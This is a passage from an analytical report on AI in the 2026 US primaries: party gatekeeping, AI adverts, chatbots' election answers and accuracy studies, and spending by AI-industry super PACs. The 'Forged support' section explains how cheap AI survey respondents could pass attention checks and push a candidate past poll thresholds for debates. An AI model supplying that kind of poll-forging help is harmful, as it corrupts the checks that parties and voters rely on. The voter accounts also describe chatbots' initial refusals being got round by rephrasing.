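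In Montana, the party could not make room for Bodnar, whom many leading Democrats preferred. Primary voters had nominated Alani Bankhead, who stayed in the race and accused her party's leaders of abandoning her, as NOTUS's *Are Montana Democrats Abandoning Their Own Candidate?* reported in August. In the early count, Bodnar and Bankhead together won 49.7 percent of the vote, and Alme won with 48.5. Without Bankhead in the race, some of her voters would have stayed at home or chosen Alme, so nobody can be sure that Bodnar would have won. Party gatekeeping failed here through a primary, as it ordinarily does in the United States, and AI had no part in it.

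In a stranger case in Alaska, Eric Hafner ran for the House as a Democrat while in a federal prison in New York for threatening to kill judges and police officers. His biography in the state's election materials did not mention that he was in prison. Voters received anonymous text messages supporting him, and Hill's campaign put out yard signs calling him a fake Democrat. Hafner won nearly 8 percent of the vote.

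The ranked ballots give a sense of how much that hurt Hill. In *The Alaska Race That's Closer Than the First-Choice Numbers Suggest*, Hanson (2026) ran an unofficial count before the state's own. As the other candidates were eliminated, Hill gained about 12,400 votes and Begich about 3,600, while some 13,600 ballots went to neither. Begich finished about 8,000 votes ahead. Many of those 13,600 voters may have disliked both men. But a prisoner on the other side of the country drew almost 22,000 first-choice votes with "Democrat" beside his name, a label Hill could not use even though he had the party's endorsement and over $2 million.

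Candidates also raised money through the party. In 2025 ActBlue, the platform that handles most small donations to Democrats, began deciding case by case which independents could use it, a process close to vetting. *Bill Hill Raised $1.17 Million* (Shinners, 2026) lists the factors ActBlue considers, including whether a Democrat is in the race, whether the party has endorsed the independent and whether the candidate shares Democratic priorities. Bodnar had raised $1.76 million through ActBlue by late August, roughly half his total. Republicans then used the donations to argue that the independents who received them were Democrats in disguise. Independents can use other platforms, and software can write their appeals, but neither gives them ActBlue's existing donors.

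### Japan's Team Mirai

Takahiro Anno won about 150,000 votes for governor of Tokyo in 2024, and his AI avatar answered 8,600 questions. Even if each question had come from a different person who then voted for him, those people would make up less than 6 percent of his voters. Press coverage of the avatar probably mattered more than its answers did.

Team Mirai, the party he founded afterwards, could win seats in a way that American independents cannot. Japan allocates some upper house seats to parties in proportion to their national vote. In 2025 Team Mirai won one seat with about 2.6 percent of that vote, whereas an American candidate with 2.6 percent in every state would win nothing. In February 2026 the party won 11 seats in the lower house.

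Team Mirai's software lets members of the public discuss its manifesto with an AI chatbot and propose changes, a job that a larger party would give to policy staff and local branches. This is better evidence than anything in the American campaigns that a small group can run a party cheaply. But it has not made Japanese parties less able to choose their own candidates. Team Mirai, once an outsider, now decides who goes on its list, as its rivals do on theirs.

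### Who paid for AI adverts

Campaigns and groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated adverts in the 2026 midterms, Nieman Lab reported in November, citing the journalism institute Poynter. The reported increase of over 3,000 times since 2024 means little, because it implies a 2024 total of about $60,000, and the count very likely missed some of that year's adverts. The $187 million is a little over 1 percent of the $15 billion or more that campaigns and outside groups spent on the whole 2024 cycle.

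About 90 percent of the adverts came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. So established organisations held most of the money, which fits the Republican Senate committee's early enthusiasm for AI and the Democrats' caution. The money was spent on getting the adverts seen, which AI has not made cheaper and which favours whoever already has donors.

The figure leaves out adverts that nobody paid to promote, such as the Pratt videos, so it understates what outsiders did. It may also miss some paid ones. Fortune reported in October that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70 percent of which did not disclose its use.

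A group affiliated with a party does not always support that party's sitting members. In May, Thomas Massie, the Kentucky congressman Trump's allies had set out to remove, lost his Republican primary to Ed Gallrein. Schneid reports that both sides complained about AI adverts from super PACs. One advert accused Massie of "cheating on the America First movement" and showed him with two Democratic congresswomen in a scene that never took place. Massie said afterwards that these adverts had worked on older voters.

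A losing candidate has reason to say that, and Trump's opposition might have been enough to beat him without any AI. But the case runs against the theory in one respect, because the AI adverts attacked a member who had defied his party's leader, and the leader's side won. Cheap, convincing fakes can help a leader enforce loyalty as easily as they can help a rebel.

### Forged support

Parties and donors often use polls and donor numbers to decide whom to take seriously. In presidential contests, the national committees set formal minimums for both. To qualify for the first Republican debate of the 2024 race, a candidate needed 40,000 donors and at least 1 percent support in three polls. An unknown candidate who misses the debate loses the best chance of free attention, so these minimums determine who has a real opportunity to run.

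A candidate with no support could reach the 1 percent debate threshold in a poll of 1,000 people with ten fake answers, which would cost 50 cents at Sean Westwood's price of five cents per AI answer. The candidate would have to do this in three polls, and suddenly appearing in all of them might look odd. The attention checks that pollsters use to catch careless or automated answers would probably not help, since Westwood's AI respondent passed 99.8 percent of them.

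This shows what someone could do, but forging a candidacy would take much more. Some pollsters call phone numbers or write to addresses chosen at random, and it is much harder to get an AI respondent into those samples than into an online panel that anyone can join. Online panels are cheaper, though, and in a House primary they may be the only polling there is.

Donor thresholds are harder to fake. Every donor needs a name and a way to pay, and giving money in another person's name is a federal crime. A rich candidate can still meet the threshold legally. Doug Burgum, then governor of North Dakota, got into the first Republican debate after sending $20 gift cards to people who gave his campaign $1. AI does not make this cheaper, because most of the cost is the gift cards.

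The national committees set these rules, including which polls to accept. If fake respondents become common, a committee could refuse online panels, or give less weight to polls and more to endorsements from elected officials. Either change would give party insiders more say over who reaches the debate stage.

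## What chatbots tell voters who ask about candidates

A campaign that texts voters hears back from about one in a hundred. A voter who asks ChatGPT or Claude about a race starts the conversation herself, so general chatbots avoid the problem of getting voters to respond, which limits chatbots built to persuade. But general chatbots depend on what other people have written about the candidates, and in many primaries that is very little.

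### How many voters ask

In an October survey of 5,273 people, the Pew Research Center found that 8 percent of American adults had used chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. Most of these users were looking up candidates or issues, according to *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026). *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that, of the 427 users, 76 percent wanted candidates' positions and 65 percent wanted to know about candidates' lives and careers. Forty percent, or about 3 percent of all adults, asked for suggestions about how to choose.

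If primary voters behaved like the adults in Pew's survey, about 1,700 of the 54,000 voters in the example House primary would ask a chatbot how to choose. That is three times as many as would answer a campaign's texts at the Wisconsin rate. The real number could be lower, since Pew asked in the last weeks before a general election, when people pay the most attention to politics. It could also be higher, since primary voters can't choose by party label.

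Polls that ask about people's plans give larger figures. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, from the newsletter caucusai, reports a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters in which 15 percent said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, while 68 percent planned to rely on news articles and 62 percent on friends, family and colleagues. Only 9 percent of voters who had not decided which party to support for Congress planned to use a chatbot, although it could influence them most easily. The pollsters recruited respondents through digital adverts and text messages, so the sample may be more comfortable with technology than most voters.

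In March, 63 percent of American adults said they would not be comfortable using a chatbot to help them decide whom to vote for, according to Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026). But more than a third would be, several times the share who asked for such help in October.

Voters can also get an AI answer without opening a chatbot. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that six in ten American adults read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. In the May poll, 62 percent of voters planned to look up candidates on Google, though it is unclear how many of those searches will produce a summary.

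### How voters get an answer

The *New York Times* interviewed people who had used chatbots to fill in their 2026 primary ballots, for an article that *The Philadelphia Inquirer* reprinted as *Who should I vote for?* Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles County, photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined, but when she asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and help voting strategically, it linked to voter guides and described each race. Taylor wanted to keep Spencer Pratt out of the mayoral runoff, and Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman.

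Chris Johnson, a registered Republican in Atlanta who considers himself a libertarian, asked ChatGPT which candidate in his state's primary was the most libertarian. It avoided naming one at first. When he told it to go by the candidates' voting history, it suggested Brad Raffensperger, the Georgia secretary of state, who ran for governor and lost.

In California, Robert Siebelink faced a ballot with 61 candidates for governor. He uploaded it and asked Claude which candidates best matched his values. After narrowing the field to two Democrats, Xavier Becerra and Tom Steyer, he asked how to vote strategically and chose Becerra. He filled in the whole ballot in less than half an hour. Rikki Powers, a Democrat in Baltimore, also used Claude and checked some of its links. He said his research took one hour, compared with 20 before the previous election.

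These people were willing to tell a reporter about an unusual habit, so they are probably keener on chatbots than most users. But their accounts show how little a chatbot's first refusal matters, since the two people who were refused both got help by describing what they wanted in a candidate.

AI companies' own rules allow chatbots to help voters assess candidates. Before the 2024 election, OpenAI said it had instructed ChatGPT to "not express political preferences or recommend candidates even when asked explicitly" (Atkinson and Saproza, *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, 2026). Atkinson and Saproza found that the models they tried would usually recommend a party if pressed. In 2026 OpenAI said it was monitoring its models for bias to keep ChatGPT's answers "politically neutral" (NPR, *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote*, 2026). Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter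 whom NPR interviewed, had once received a flat refusal when he raised politics with a chatbot. In September 2026 ChatGPT told him that it shouldn't tell him how to vote, but that it could investigate candidates using criteria he chose.

Anthropic says that people who ask Claude about politics should get balanced answers that help them reach their own conclusions, and that it trains the model to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth. When users ask about elections, Claude displays a banner that sends them to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter information service.

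A ban on recommending candidates restricts the wording of a chatbot's answer more than its effect. If a voter supplies criteria and the chatbot ranks one candidate first, it has recommended that candidate. Rules about balance between viewpoints also do little in a primary, where two rivals may hold the same views and differ mainly in how much has been written about them.

### Correct facts and missing candidates

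Researchers at MIT ran the largest test of chatbots' election answers during the 2024 presidential race. From July to November, they put 12,000 questions to a dozen leading models almost every day and collected more than 16 million answers (Fortune, 2025). They found that a model could answer the same question differently depending on how users described themselves. Those models are now obsolete, and newer ones do much better on tests of basic facts.

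States United, an American nonprofit that works on elections, put common voter questions to the free version of ChatGPT and to Google's AI search summaries. Its *AI and Elections* reports factual errors in 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9 percent of Google's in the first round, in September and October 2025. In the second round, in January and February 2026, the researchers checked 402 answers about voting in Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania and found no factual errors.

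The lists of candidates were much worse. When asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9 percent of its answers, and Google's summaries did so in 44.4 percent. Both did better on the races for attorney general and secretary of state, where ChatGPT's lists were incomplete about a third of the time. The percentages for governor could come from as few as 27 answers across the two systems, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures.

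Arizona accounted for much of the incompleteness. Every answer about its race for governor was incomplete, compared with 44.4 percent in Pennsylvania. At least nine people had declared for governor in Arizona, and others could still enter the race. ChatGPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, linking to it an average of 5.6 times per answer about candidates for governor, and neither system normally linked to the state's official list.

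States United calls this a structural weakness, because chatbots check the web only periodically while candidates enter and leave. Part of the problem should disappear once a state publishes its final ballot. But donors, activists and journalists decide whom to take seriously in the early months, and a candidate missing from chatbots' answers during that time may struggle to get their attention.

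During the study, from about 2 February 2026, Google often replaced its written summaries for election questions with a plain list of links, and the average answer fell from about 225 words to nine. When the researchers asked Google's AI why, its answer gave both accuracy and making AI search more profitable as reasons, but a model's explanation of its owner's decisions is weak evidence of the real motive. The change shows that one company can abruptly alter how much millions of people read about an election before they click on a link.

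Other tests found many more errors than States United did. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 15 questions about voting rules in each of ten states. In English, 12 percent of the answers were wrong or out of date, and another 16 percent left out something a voter needed. The share of accurate and complete answers was 71 percent in English and 55 percent in Spanish. The models handled false claims well, and none endorsed them more than 4 percent of the time.

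The research company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about news topics. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

These results probably differ mostly because the tests asked different kinds of questions. States United asked for things like the date of a primary, which a model can copy from an official page. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states whose voting rules had recently changed or been challenged in court. Forum AI asked about current politics, where the facts change and reporters disagree. Questions about a little-known candidate are more like Forum AI's, and none of these tests checked what chatbots say about such a candidate's record.

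### What voters learn

Using a chatbot could still leave voters better informed. Yamil Velez, one of the political scientists behind the eight-week persuasion experiment, told the *New York Times* that few voters would spend hours researching their options in a county clerk's office. The fair comparison for chatbots is what people already do, such as searching the web.

*Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, compares chatbots with search engines. In a survey around the 2024 general election, researchers there found that 13 percent of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice. They then asked 2,858 people how far they agreed with true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines. Each person researched two of these subjects with either a chatbot or a search engine and rated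 the claims again. Belief in the true claims rose and belief in the false ones fell by almost the same amount in both groups, even when the researchers had told the chatbot to be persuasive.

The result is reassuring about national issues, where chatbots have plenty of good writing to draw on. It is weaker evidence about their answers on a state legislative race that no reporter has covered. Voters told NPR they used chatbots for, among other things, races low on the ballot, which get less news coverage.

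Chatbots built for voters might do better. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, using a chatbot that drew on nonpartisan information about the 2024 general election. People who used it rated its information as trustworthy and unbiased. They also said they were more likely to vote and felt more warmly towards the other party's supporters. These ratings don't show that the information was accurate, however, and people who say they will vote don't always do so. Velez would like AI tools for voters to use a checked database like this, but people who photograph their ballots are using general chatbots that search the whole web.

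### Matching voters to parties

Voting advice applications are websites that ask people their views on policy and tell them which party is closest. They have been common in Europe for about two decades, and two studies from 2026 tested whether general chatbots could do the same job.

For *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), the Civil Liberties Union for Europe tested the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini shortly before the Hungarian election of April 2026. Its researchers presented party positions from a Hungarian voting advice application as a voter's own opinions and asked each chatbot whom to support, ten times for each set of opinions. Gemini always recognised the views of Fidesz, the governing party, but it named Tisza, the main challenger, as the best match for Tisza's own positions only once in ten attempts.

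ChatGPT never did. It mentioned Tisza in only two of its ten answers, and five pointed to the Democratic Coalition, a small party with little chance of entering parliament. All ten answers discussed parties that were not running.

Tisza became a major party only in 2024, so outdated information is a likely cause of the omission. A voter who followed ChatGPT's advice would have left the strongest opposition party for one that might win no seats. The report is preliminary and the samples are tiny, but it is hard to attribute a party's absence from most of ten identical tests to chance.

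Atkinson and Saproza ran a much larger test, with 6,022 Germans who had voted in the 2025 federal election. A survey had asked them for their positions on taxes and spending, immigration and climate change, on a scale from 1 to 11, and how important each issue was to them, from 1 to 5. The researchers gave these numbers to Gemini 3 Flash, without any personal details, and told it to recommend a party for each voter. They scored the match between a voter and a party as follows:

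congruence = −(sum over the three issues of importance × distance between voter and party)

A party at 7 on immigration loses 10 points with a voter who is at 9 and gives the issue an importance of 5, because the two-point gap is multiplied by 5. A perfect match scores zero. The parties' positions came from a survey of experts, so the formula could also pick the best party for each voter, much as a voting advice application would.

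Gemini chose the same party as the formula for just under 70 percent of voters. Its choice was closer to voters' views than the party they had voted for in just over half of cases, and further away in about 12 percent. The improvement was 43 percent larger for people least interested in politics than for those most interested. Voting advice applications mostly attract people who already follow politics, so chatbots might help the voters those applications miss.

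Gemini also consistently recommended some parties too often and others too rarely. It recommended the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) to 29 percent of the voters, while the formula chose it for 19 percent and about 15 percent had voted for it. It recommended the Left party (Die Linke) to under 2 percent, against 5 percent for the formula. In most of its errors, Gemini recommended the wrong party on the correct side of politics. The researchers think one possible reason is that the AfD gets far more coverage than small parties and therefore appears more often in the model's training text.

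The test is easier for the chatbot than real use would be. Nobody describes their politics to a chatbot as three pairs of numbers, and real users bring a history of earlier conversations. Matching on policy would also work badly in an American primary. If two Republicans hold nearly the same positions, their scores will be nearly equal, and the chatbot's ranking will depend on whatever other information it has about them.

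### Whom the answers favour

No test has compared how chatbots describe party-endorsed candidates and outsiders in the same primary. The evidence so far suggests that coverage matters more than a candidate's relationship with the party. Velez thinks current tools probably help candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find.

In West Virginia, for example, Johnson asked ChatGPT about immigration in the Senate race between Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican incumbent, and Rachel Fetty Anderson, her Democratic challenger. ChatGPT could list Capito's positions on border enforcement and particular laws. It explained that Fetty Anderson had published less detail and that it had avoided assigning her generic Democratic positions without evidence. This was more honest than guessing, but it meant the answer included less in her favor.

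In the newspaper interviews, Claude's tactical advice favoured an incumbent mayor, and ChatGPT suggested a man who already held statewide office. Both answers also fit the expectation that chatbots will tend to favour incumbents and well-known candidates. But two cases are weak evidence, and voters choosing without a chatbot often prefer familiar names too.

But coverage also helps some candidates whom party leaders dislike. If Atkinson and Saproza are right about why Gemini recommended the AfD so often, the same mechanism could have helped Donald Trump in the 2016 primaries, given how much coverage he received. As Tisza's case shows, a new party can be prominent in the news and still be almost missing from a chatbot's answers if the model relies on older information. Outsiders nobody has written about have the most to lose, and they are also the easiest for party insiders to ignore.

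A chatbot's opinion about who can win would bear more directly on gatekeeping. The preprint *Algorithmic Electability* (2026) describes a way to measure it. Six models rated the electability, competence and leadership of 18 fictional candidates who had the same qualifications but different sexual orientations, gender identities and leadership styles. The models repeated the ratings over several sessions, for a total of 540 evaluations. Because the qualifications are identical, a consistent difference in the ratings must come from identity or leadership style. Researchers could use the same design to study parties by adding an endorsement from party leaders to half of the profiles and checking whether the ratings rise.

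The *New York Times* reports that campaign strategists have begun trying to get more favourable answers from chatbots by publishing more material online in formats that chatbots are more likely to draw on, such as bullet points. This costs much less than television advertising, so it is one of the few forms of voter contact that an outsider can afford as easily as an incumbent. An unknown candidate who posts a detailed position on every local issue could fill the gap that hurt Fetty Anderson.

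Rivals can also fill gaps in the information about a candidate. Earlier research by de la Fuente's organisation, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found that hostile actors can influence chatbots by publishing on subjects where reliable information is scarce, which researchers call data voids. A House primary in a district without a local newspaper is close to a data void. A super PAC could publish pages of accusations against a newcomer, and a chatbot might find little to counter them.

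### Endorsements, values and tactics

A chatbot can pass party cues on to voters. When Mia Taylor asked for progressive groups, Claude led her to their voter guides, so she could follow endorsements she hadn't known about. If allied groups are part of the party, as Bawn and colleagues argue, this strengthened the party's influence over her vote. It also saved the groups the cost of reaching her by post.

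A chatbot can also replace cues such as endorsements. Chris Johnson asked for the most libertarian candidate and got the name of a man who had refused to help Trump overturn his 2020 defeat in Georgia. A Republican who followed Trump's endorsements would have been unlikely to choose him. Siebelink compared 61 candidates with his own values and did not need anyone's endorsement to narrow them down. This kind of question weakens party leaders most because it lets voters judge unfamiliar candidates with almost no effort.

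A third possibility is that the chatbot mostly repeats the voter's own opinions. David Rand, a Cornell researcher who studies AI persuasion, gave a chatbot an hour-long video of a school board forum and asked which candidates best matched his values. Friends who knew local politics agreed with the choices, but Rand warns that AI tends to describe candidates from the voter's point of view. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that people may come away more confident without having learned more.

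In a primary, mirroring would favour whichever candidate the voter already leaned towards. For voters with no initial preference, it would favour the candidate whose published positions sound most like their own views, and a campaign can write those positions with that in mind.

Taylor and Siebelink also asked for tactical advice. Giving it is the closest chatbots come to doing the work of party leaders. In a crowded race, supporters of the same party need to agree on one candidate or risk splitting their vote. The top two candidates in California's primary for governor advance to the November election whatever their party, so with 61 candidates running, a split vote was a real danger. If thousands of Democrats asked the same chatbot and it named the same candidate each time, its answers would signal which candidate could win, with no party leader involved.

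Chatbots could unite a party's voters behind a candidate only if their answers to those voters agreed. Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III are studying what chatbots told voters in 2026, but Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports that it is too early for them to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy. If answers vary by user, two Democrats who describe themselves differently could get opposite advice about the same race, and uniting them would still take endorsements they both trust.

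## What AI companies' money did in the 2026 primaries

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence nominations by paying for adverts. The two largest networks of AI super PACs spent $50.7 million on the 2026 congressional primaries. Nearly all the candidates they supported won, but most of those candidates were already favourites. In the race where the networks spent the most, voters chose a candidate neither network had supported.

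### The Fairshake model

A super PAC cannot control who appears on the ballot, but it can do some of a party's gatekeeping. It vets candidates on the one issue its donors care about, pays for adverts for those it likes and makes the race more expensive for those it opposes. Primaries for safe seats are especially well suited to this. A super PAC may also influence legislators it spends nothing on, because those who have watched a colleague face millions of dollars in hostile adverts may decide not to sponsor a similar bill.

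The cryptocurrency industry set the pattern in 2024. According to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), its super PAC, Fairshake, raised a huge fund, attacked candidates who wanted stricter rules and supported friendly or persuadable ones in both parties. Sledge says Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars, while CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) puts the figure at $200 million. CNBC also credits the campaign with a law on stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar) and progress on a second bill. But Republicans, who were generally friendlier to the industry, won the White House and both chambers of Congress that year, so the law might have passed anyway.

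The largest AI network deliberately copied Fairshake. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of technology writer Molly White's spending tracker, reports that the two share a strategist. Both also have separate committees for Democrats and Republicans.

### Who pays and what they want

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm has invested in OpenAI, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. Its lead committee funds Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which works in Republican ones. According to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), the network said it had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, but Citation Needed finds only about $80 million in its super PACs' accounts.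 The rest may include pledges and money for a linked nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors.

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded the rival group, Public First Action. It is a nonprofit connected to three super PACs, one for each party and one that works with both. It had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Like Build American AI, it does not disclose its donors, though Carson says they include employees of OpenAI and Google.

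Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has disclosed that it gave a nonprofit $40 million in two gifts by July. Anthropic (2026) says that the gifts were for public education and policy work and that the nonprofit cannot use them to influence any candidate's election. If they cover the nonprofit's other work, though, it can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own to the Public First super PAC, which can spend it on campaigns, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

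Leading the Future wants national rules that would override stricter state laws, and argues that differing state rules hold back innovation. Public First opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes stronger safeguards. It also wants the developers of the most powerful models to disclose more about how they manage risks. CNBC found the two sides closer than they appear in their adverts. Both accept some safeguards, such as protection for children online, and Carson says a comprehensive federal law could replace state ones.

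Both networks have a commercial interest in the outcome. In KERA News' *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), White told NPR that the hostility between them mirrors the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic responds to such criticism by saying that good rules would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. Leading the Future says its approach would help the United States stay ahead of China.

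### How they picked races

Leading the Future spent $37.6 million in 50 races. It spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans, $10.6 million supporting Democrats, and the remaining $8.2 million opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, in New York.

Many of the candidates the network supported already had their party's backing. Fox News reported that the network planned to spend $1.5 million on three Republicans in reliably Republican districts in Georgia, Montana and Iowa, and Trump had already endorsed two of them. American Mission also spent $1.2 million on Julia Letlow, who had Trump's support in her race against Senator Bill Cassidy in Louisiana. Among Democrats, Think Big spent about $1 million each on two sitting members of Congress from New York, Ritchie Torres and Joseph Morelle.

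The spending was riskier in crowded primaries for open seats. Chris Gober won the Republican nomination for a House seat in Texas after American Mission spent about $747,000 on him, nearly half of the advertising on his behalf, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). A group that pays for that much of a new candidate's advertising is doing a job that a party committee or its donors would once have done.

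Public First chose fewer races and generally spent more on each. It also supported sitting members, including Valerie Foushee, the North Carolina Democrat who won her primary by about 1,200 votes.

In the March primaries in Illinois, AI and cryptocurrency groups paid for television adverts and fliers that rarely mentioned either industry, Fortune (2026) reported. The Texas Tribune found much the same in Texas. This makes sense as advertising, since few people choose a candidate because of AI policy. It also means a candidate can win with an industry's help while most voters never learn what the industry wanted. When a party leader or an interest group endorses a candidate, voters at least know who is vouching for that candidate.

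Meta, the owner of Facebook, set up its own committees and concentrated on the states, where legislators have written most of the AI laws. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) lists $45 million for a bipartisan committee that fights state AI bills and $65 million for two more, one for each party. Meta also has a committee for California races and joined Google in funding another focused on the state's legislature. Chenoweth (2026) reports in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that AI groups had spent more than $20 million on state races by August, most of it from Meta and Google. State legislative campaigns usually cost far less than congressional ones, so the same amount should go further in a state race.

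### The fight over Alex Bores

Jerry Nadler was retiring from New York's 12th congressional district, a safe Democratic seat in central Manhattan. Bores, a 35-year-old member of the State Assembly and a former engineer at the data company Palantir, entered the race in October 2025. He was a main sponsor of the RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards.

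Before the bill became law, Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties. Leading the Future supports the final version. It opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for the tougher version, CNBC reported.

An early advert against him warned that such laws would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". Another asked whether he should be the person "shaping AI safety for our kids", according to ArcaMax. Public First made the same law its main argument for electing him, and its adverts presented him as a computer engineer who had seen the dangers for himself. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that Leading the Future had already spent $1.1 million when Public First's Democratic committee put $450,000 into the race in February.

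The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million, or about 42 percent, on Bores. Some reports put the Bores total at $27 million to $30 million because they include smaller groups that also supported him.

| Group | Purpose | Spent | Main backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | For Bores | $13–15 million | Mostly undisclosed |
| You Can Push Back | For Bores | $3.3 million | Chris Larsen, cryptocurrency billionaire |
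| Dream NYC | For Bores | More than $1.7 million | An Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee |
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | $8.2 million | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans |
| Separate super PAC | For Lasher | $10 million | Michael Bloomberg |

Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, won. Nadler, his former employer, had endorsed him, as had Hochul and former mayor Bloomberg, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. With 85 percent of the vote counted, Lasher led Bores 39 percent to 35 percent, according to Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). The final gap was about 5,000 votes. If it stayed near four percentage points, roughly 125,000 people voted, and outside groups spent about $300 per voter.

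Lasher was hardly the AI industry's choice. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a pause on building data centres, and he told supporters he would not take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies". He also promised to pursue the same regulation as the man he had beaten (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

### What the money did in New York

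Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode AI, a group that supports regulation, argues that the attacks helped Bores. He told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future entered the race and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. He also noticed that the network did not celebrate Bores's defeat. Its co-leader, Josh Vlasto, said only that it would keep supporting candidates who favour a national framework. Carson said he would welcome another such fight because this one had made more voters aware of AI safety.

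Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, was unconvinced. "You only need to spin when you don't succeed," he said in an article republished by Encode AI. He thought Public First had wanted to show that it could elect a champion of AI regulation and had failed.

Bores's rise in the polls is weak evidence for Calvin's account, because his supporters were spending more than twice as much as his opponents at the time, and little-known candidates often gain support as voters learn their names. Polls taken before mid-February would be the best evidence, because Leading the Future had spent heavily by then and Public First had barely begun. If Bores rose sharply in those polls, the attacks probably helped him. If he rose only after the adverts supporting him began, Public First's money is the more likely explanation.

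The attacks could still have caused Bores's defeat. If about 2,500 of Lasher's voters had chosen Bores instead, the two would have tied, and $8.2 million of advertising might have changed that many votes. But Lasher had the support of prominent Democrats and $10 million of advertising, and Rogelberg reports that he had been expected to win.

The race therefore fits the view that party insiders still do well when they agree. Public First and its allies spent at least $18 million to elect someone other than the leaders' candidate, and lost. Leading the Future attacked that candidate's main rival, so its money and the leaders' endorsements favored the same candidate, and the result cannot show how much each contributed.

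### Why nearly every supported candidate won

By early July, according to CNBC, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries, two had not yet faced voters and one, Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois, had lost. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost. Fortune reported in March that the AI and cryptocurrency industries "spent big and lost often" in Illinois, but it counted both industries together. By CNBC's count, only one of Leading the Future's candidates lost there.

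The near-perfect record says more about which candidates the networks chose than about what their money achieved. Kovacevich points out that AI groups mostly support sitting members, who overwhelmingly win. Suppose that a group supports 28 candidates. Twenty are sitting members with a 97 percent chance of winning their primaries, and eight are favourites for open seats with an 80 percent chance. Even if it spends nothing, it should expect about 26 wins:

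20 × 0.97 + 8 × 0.80 = 25.8

These probabilities are invented, but they show that a group can have a record like Leading the Future's without changing a single result.

Larger sums did not bring more reliable wins. White, in *Election results*, scored the primary spending of AI and cryptocurrency groups in 88 seats. They got what they wanted in 80, failed in four and had mixed results in four, a success rate of 91 percent. But 28 percent of the money went to the losing side, and most of that must have been spent in the other eight seats. Similarly, Leading the Future spent the most, $1.4 million, on Jackson, the one candidate it supported in a primary who lost.

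Money may still have an effect, since groups spend most in contests that are already close. A fair test would estimate each candidate's chances before the adverts began and compare the results with those estimates. Open seats such as Gober's would be the most informative, because sitting members win so often that money can rarely change the result.

Foushee's narrow win is the most likely case of AI money deciding a nomination. Public First spent $1.6 million to help her, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). She would have lost if about 600 of her voters had switched sides, and $1.6 million of advertising could plausibly have persuaded that many. But she was also the incumbent and had other supporters and money, so the AI money may not have decided the race.

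Foushee's challenger, Nida Allam, had promised to take on the AI lobby, so the race did not pit a supporter of regulation against an opponent. The Nation (2026) argues that AI companies on both sides are opposing candidates like her, whatever the companies say about safety. On that view, Public First and Leading the Future both vet candidates for their views on AI, though they disagree about which views are acceptable.

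Whether AI money weakened party control depends on whether the industry sided with party leaders or opposed them. Many of the candidates the networks supported were sitting members or already had Trump's endorsement, so the industry was adding to the resources of candidates the party already wanted. It opposed prominent party leaders most clearly in New York, where it failed.

### November

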